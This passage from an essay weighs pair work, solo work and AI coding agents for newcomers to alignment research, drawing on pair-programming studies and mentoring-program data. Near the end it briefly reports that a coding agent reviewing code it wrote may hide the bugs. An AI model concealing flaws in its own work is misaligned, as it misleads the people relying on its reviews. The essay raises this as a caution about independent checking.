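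They should also agree on a date to decide whether to continue. Nanda's advice for sprints works well here. After a week or two, the default is to move on to something else unless the project is going really well. That way, either partner can leave without having to accuse the other of anything.

A written agreement doesn't correct blind spots that two beginners share. If Wentworth's 75% is roughly right and two newcomers from machine learning pair up at random, the chance that both start from some version of the same idea is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. Before the trial ends, the pair should show their plan to someone from a different background or to a more experienced researcher and ask what is wrong with it.

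## What studies of pairs, teams and mentors show

The best experimental evidence on working in pairs comes from programming, where researchers have compared pairs with individuals since the 1990s, and from puzzles that psychologists give to groups. Neither is much like alignment research. Pair programmers share one computer, while research partners usually divide the work. Most of the experiments also lasted hours, not the months a research project takes.

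### Quality and labour

*The effectiveness of pair programming* (Hannay, Dyba and colleagues, 2009) combined experiments comparing pairs with solo programmers. On average, pairs did slightly better work and finished moderately sooner, but used moderately more labour. Results varied widely between experiments. There were also signs of publication bias (disappointing results may have stayed unpublished), so the real gain in quality could be even smaller.

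If a task takes one person time *T* and a pair time *t*, the pair uses 2*t*/*T* times as much labour, because both people's hours count. A pair saves labour only if it finishes in less than half the time one person would need.

*All I Really Need to Know About Pair Programming*, an early article promoting the practice, describes an experiment by John Nosek in which five experienced programmers worked alone and ten worked in pairs. It reports that the pairs finished "40% more quickly". The pairs took 30 minutes on average and the individuals 42, so the pairs worked 40% faster but finished in 29% less time. Each pair used 60 person-minutes on average, compared with 42 for an individual. These figures exclude debugging.

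A much larger experiment compared beginners with experts. For *Evaluating Pair Programming with Respect to System Complexity and Programmer Expertise* (2007), Arisholm, Gallis and colleagues hired 295 professional consultants for a day each to make several changes to an existing program, working as 98 pairs and 99 individuals. The program was either fairly simple or more complex. Overall, pairs were no more likely to get the changes right and not significantly faster, and they used 84% more labour to complete the tasks correctly.

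| Comparison | Pair's time relative to one person | Pair's labour relative to one person |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even | 50% | 100% |
| Nosek's experiment | 71% | 143% |
| Arisholm and colleagues, simpler program | 80% | 160% |
| Arisholm and colleagues, all tasks | 92% | 184% |

The overall figures combine different results for the two programs. On the simpler one, pairs finished 20% sooner than individuals and were about as accurate, and the time savings were mainly among intermediate and senior programmers. On the complex one, pairs took about as long as individuals, but their proportion of correct solutions was 48% higher, mainly because juniors did better in pairs.

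The result for juniors on the complex program is the most relevant to newcomers, whose first project is usually hard for them. But it is less reliable than you might expect from such a large experiment. The people who worked alone came from an earlier experiment, so participants weren't randomly assigned to work alone or in pairs. Also, a junior consultant changing someone else's program knows what it is supposed to do, while a newcomer to research often doesn't know what result to expect.

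Even a 48% gain may not justify doubling the labour, because the second person could have tried the task separately. Suppose 40% of individuals solve it. With that gain, 59% of pairs would solve it, but at least one of two people working separately would succeed 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). Pairs do better only if individuals succeed more than about 52% of the time. Somebody still has to recognise which separate attempt is right, which is harder in research than in programming. But if two newcomers analyse the same data separately and get different answers, they at least know that something is wrong.

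Vanhanen and Lassenius ran a study closer in length to a research project. They randomly formed five teams, and each team spent 400 hours on the same software project. Three teams programmed in pairs, and in the other two each member programmed alone. The first tasks took considerably more working hours in pairs, but later differences were small. Because of this slow start, the paired teams got less done overall.

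The paired teams also wrote code with fewer defects, but the software they delivered had more. They tested the finished system less carefully, perhaps because they trusted the checking they had done while writing it. Research pairs could easily make the same mistake and treat a result as verified because two people were present when it appeared. With only five teams, one unusually good or bad team could have produced much of the difference. Everybody in the experiment had teammates, so it tested the effect of sharing a keyboard and provides little evidence about working without any collaborator.

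A group may beat the average individual simply because it is more likely to contain someone good, so psychologists have used a harder but fairer test, which compares the group with the best of the same number of people working separately. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), Laughlin and colleagues had people match ten letters to the ten numbers they stood for. On each trial, the solvers proposed an equation in letters, saw the answer in letters, guessed part of the code, and learned whether the guess was right. The task resembles research a little, since a well-chosen equation rules out more possibilities than a careless one.

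In a study of 760 students solving a number puzzle, groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of people working alone, and they proposed more complex equations. Groups of four and five did no better than groups of three, and pairs performed at the same level as two people working separately, according to Scientific American's *Better Than Individuals*. Wiley and Jensen's *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (2006) reports a similar result with another number puzzle, on which groups of three did better than both pairs and the best individuals.

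These findings slightly favour teams the size of LASR Labs' over pairs. But the Illinois experiment counted trials, not hours, and a group of three might spend longer discussing each trial. A puzzle like this also has a single answer that everyone accepts once they see it. Three newcomers discussing an ambiguous experiment may never agree on an answer, and they have more schedules to coordinate than a pair does.

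### Learning

A pair can do better work without either person learning more. Suppose two students would get 80 and 60 on an assignment working alone, but together they hand in the stronger student's version. Both get 80, which raises the average mark from 70 although neither has learned anything. A test that each student later takes alone is better evidence of learning.

Reviews of pair programming in teaching often mix the two kinds of mark, and their findings differ. Umapathy and Ritzhaupt (2017), in *A meta-analysis of pair-programming in computer programming courses*, covered 3,308 students and found benefits for assignments, exams and pass rates, but not for students' attitudes. *Empirical studies of pair programming for CS/SE teaching in higher education*, a review of 74 papers, found better assignment grades and higher satisfaction, and identified students' skill level as the factor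 that most affected how well pairing worked. *Pair programming as a teaching tool*, a review of nine publications, found little effect on exams or assignments.

A more recent meta-analysis, Şahin and Zelyurt's *Eşli Programlama Öğretimi Yaklaşımının Akademik Başarıya Etkisi* (2024), combined 13 studies from schools and universities and found that pairing raised achievement by 0.58 standard deviations. This estimate gives small studies almost as much weight as large ones, and it falls to 0.13 when large studies count for more. One of the tests also indicated publication bias. Şahin and Zelyurt discount that result because their other tests did not, but the drop in the estimate is a reason to take it seriously, since it suggests that the biggest gains came from the smallest studies.

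One comparison of about 600 introductory programming students measured joint work and individual test results separately. Students who had worked in pairs wrote better programs and were more likely to complete the course, but did about as well on the final exam as those who had worked alone. Pairing may still have helped students learn. If it kept weaker students in the course who would otherwise have dropped out, the paired group's average exam score should have been lower, but it wasn't.

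The strongest study of learning is *Pair Programming in Perspective* (Bowman, Jarratt and colleagues, 2020), a randomised trial with 1,530 undergraduates at an American university. It assigned 49 lab sections to pair programming and 47 to individual work. Each teaching assistant led at least one section of each kind, so a good or bad assistant couldn't explain any difference between the two groups. Students in paired sections worked with a randomly chosen partner and changed partners about every five weeks.

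The paired sections had slightly lower course grades, by 0.13 points on a scale where an A+ is 4.33. Bowman and colleagues also ran 39 analyses of whether students took later computer science courses, passed them and got good grades. Only two results were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and both were unfavourable to pairing. Students from paired sections were also 5.2 percentage points less likely to major in computer science.

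This makes it hard to argue that beginners learn more just by working beside someone. But the labs took only 50 minutes a week, and the students didn't choose their partners or stay with them for long. Newcomers who choose each other and work together full time for three months have far more opportunity to learn from each other, though a bad match can also hold them back for longer. In the trial, the harm appeared mostly among White students whose partners had either little programming experience or a lot. That pattern comes from one university, and it isn't clear why it would hold elsewhere.

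The evidence that pairing improves motivation is also weaker than enthusiasts suggest. *All I Really Need to Know About Pair Programming* cites a survey in which 96% of programmers said they enjoyed their jobs more when pairing, and one respondent said neither partner feels able to slack off. But the respondents already programmed in pairs, and people who hated it may well have stopped. The higher completion rate among the 600 students is better evidence, because it records what people did. Still, Bowman and colleagues found no sign that pairing made students more likely to continue in the subject afterwards.

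### Peers and mentors in program data

Bowman and colleagues come close to isolating the effect of a peer, because students in both kinds of section had the same teaching assistants. Programs for alignment researchers have no comparable study. Their evidence comes mostly from surveys of people who chose to apply, got in, and then received mentoring, peers, an office and a stipend all at once.

The most detailed study is the MATS retrospective for Winter 2023-24, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues. The program accepted 63 of 429 applicants. Of those 63, 38% said mentorship was the most valuable part of MATS, slightly more than the roughly 31% (half of the rest) who named their cohort of peers.

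However, the cohort includes everyone in the building, so someone with a solo project benefits from it too. One fellow whose mentor was barely involved reported getting enough guidance from another fellow, a research manager and conversations with others in the program. This is good evidence that peers can make up for an absent mentor, at least for one person, but they did not need to be working on the same project. Working in a group also created problems for another fellow, who credited their research manager with resolving "major issues with group dynamics".

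The median fellow reported that their mentor spent only two hours a week communicating with them. Research managers also helped, and the median fellow estimated that this help was worth 10 extra productive hours over the ten-week program. Someone who is neither a mentor nor a peer can evidently provide some of the accountability that newcomers hope to get from a partner.

Nanda's exploration phase includes a sprint done in pairs, so its ratings seem directly relevant to pair work. He reports that the median participant rated the phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time. In the winter of 2023-24, 15 people took part without a stipend, which supports that rating. In a later cohort, Nanda helped 8 to 10 of those who didn't advance to write papers based on their sprint projects, and five found other mentors through taking part.

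None of this shows that pairing was responsible. Everyone did the sprint in pairs, so there is no solo group to compare them with. They also got talks, feedback, a deadline and access to Nanda, which could have produced the same rating even if pairing added nothing. Being twice as valuable as the alternative also means different things for different people, depending on whether they would otherwise have studied alone at home or had a good job. In the MATS survey, for example, 24% of fellows said they would probably have been doing alignment research without a mentor, and 21% would have been working at a technology company outside the field.

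Selection also makes the results look better. Nanda admits strong applicants, and in the winter of 2023-24, the pairs he accepted for the research phase continued their sprint projects together. Pairs that fell out or got stuck were presumably less likely to get that far. The research-phase papers therefore come from pairs that had already worked well together for two weeks, and a newcomer should expect less from an untested partner.

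A program could settle the matter by randomly assigning participants to work alone or in pairs, with the same mentor time per person, but it would need several cohorts. A cohort of 32, with half working alone and half in pairs, would produce 16 solo projects and 8 joint ones. If judges gave each project one score, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which would be very large. Detecting half a standard deviation would take about 190 people, or six cohorts (both figures assume the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect). The scores would measure project quality, so to find out who had learned more, the program would also have to give everyone a later project to do alone.

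### AI systems as partners

Newcomers once needed a partner to share the coding and question their plan. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code with little supervision, can now do both at any hour, and it won't leave mid-project for a job. On this view, a newcomer with a good agent already has a collaborator, and working with another beginner mostly adds time in meetings.

The argument is strongest for output. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of programmers' productivity and found that AI assistance raised it by 0.33 standard deviations on average. The gain was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, but close to zero in open-source projects and not statistically significant in companies. Laboratory tasks are short and self-contained, and a newcomer's throwaway projects fit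 that description better than a large company's code does.

These studies date from 2022 to 2025, and many tested GitHub Copilot, an assistant that originally suggested code as people typed. AI agents can probably do far more for a newcomer now than these studies show.

Faster coding weakens one argument for teams, that a paper is too much work for one person to finish in a season. The BlueDot facilitator estimated that a typical conference paper takes roughly 1,000 hours of junior researchers' time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 700 of those hours go on coding and running experiments and that an agent cuts them by 70%. The project then takes 510 hours, which is about what one full-time MATS fellow has in 12 weeks.

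Maier and colleagues also combined ten studies of learning, with 1,069 students in total, and found no reliable effect of AI assistance on exam performance. The average gain was 0.14 standard deviations, with a plausible range from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.47. Three of the studies let students who had learned with AI also use it in the exam, and whether they could do so significantly affected the results. Some of what these studies counted as learning may therefore have been help from AI during the exam.

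Better models won't necessarily improve this, because students may learn less when the AI does more of the work. It is less clear how much this matters to a researcher, since programming exams test skills that a researcher with an agent may rarely use, and nobody in these studies was learning to choose a research question or to doubt a surprising graph. A newcomer could use an agent to practise those decisions more often, by running five small experiments in the time that one used to take. They could also let the agent make the decisions and finish with a paper they can't defend. A human partner would probably notice this sooner, because they would ask why the pair was running an experiment and expect an answer.

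An agent can make the work less tedious, but it does little else for motivation. It can remind a newcomer of a deadline, but it has no plans that depend on the newcomer meeting that deadline.

Independent checking is the hardest part of a research partner's job to hand over to an AI agent. Agents are good at finding bugs and will criticise a plan as harshly as the user asks. But an agent has often written the code it is reviewing and may hide the bugs, as the MATS fellow Kane found with Claude. Using a fresh session or a different company's model helps, though models trained on similar data may still miss the same problems.

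The same problem can affect a human pair. If both partners ask the same model whether an analysis is sound, their two opinions come largely from one source. In the earlier invented example, an author caught 60 of 100 mistakes, and a partner with no shared blind spots raised the total to 80. If relying on the same model puts 80% of the remaining mistakes in a shared blind spot, the partner raises the total only to 64. To be much use as a checker, the partner has to do some of the work without the model, for instance by reading 50 of the raw transcripts and writing down what they show before looking at the agent's summary.
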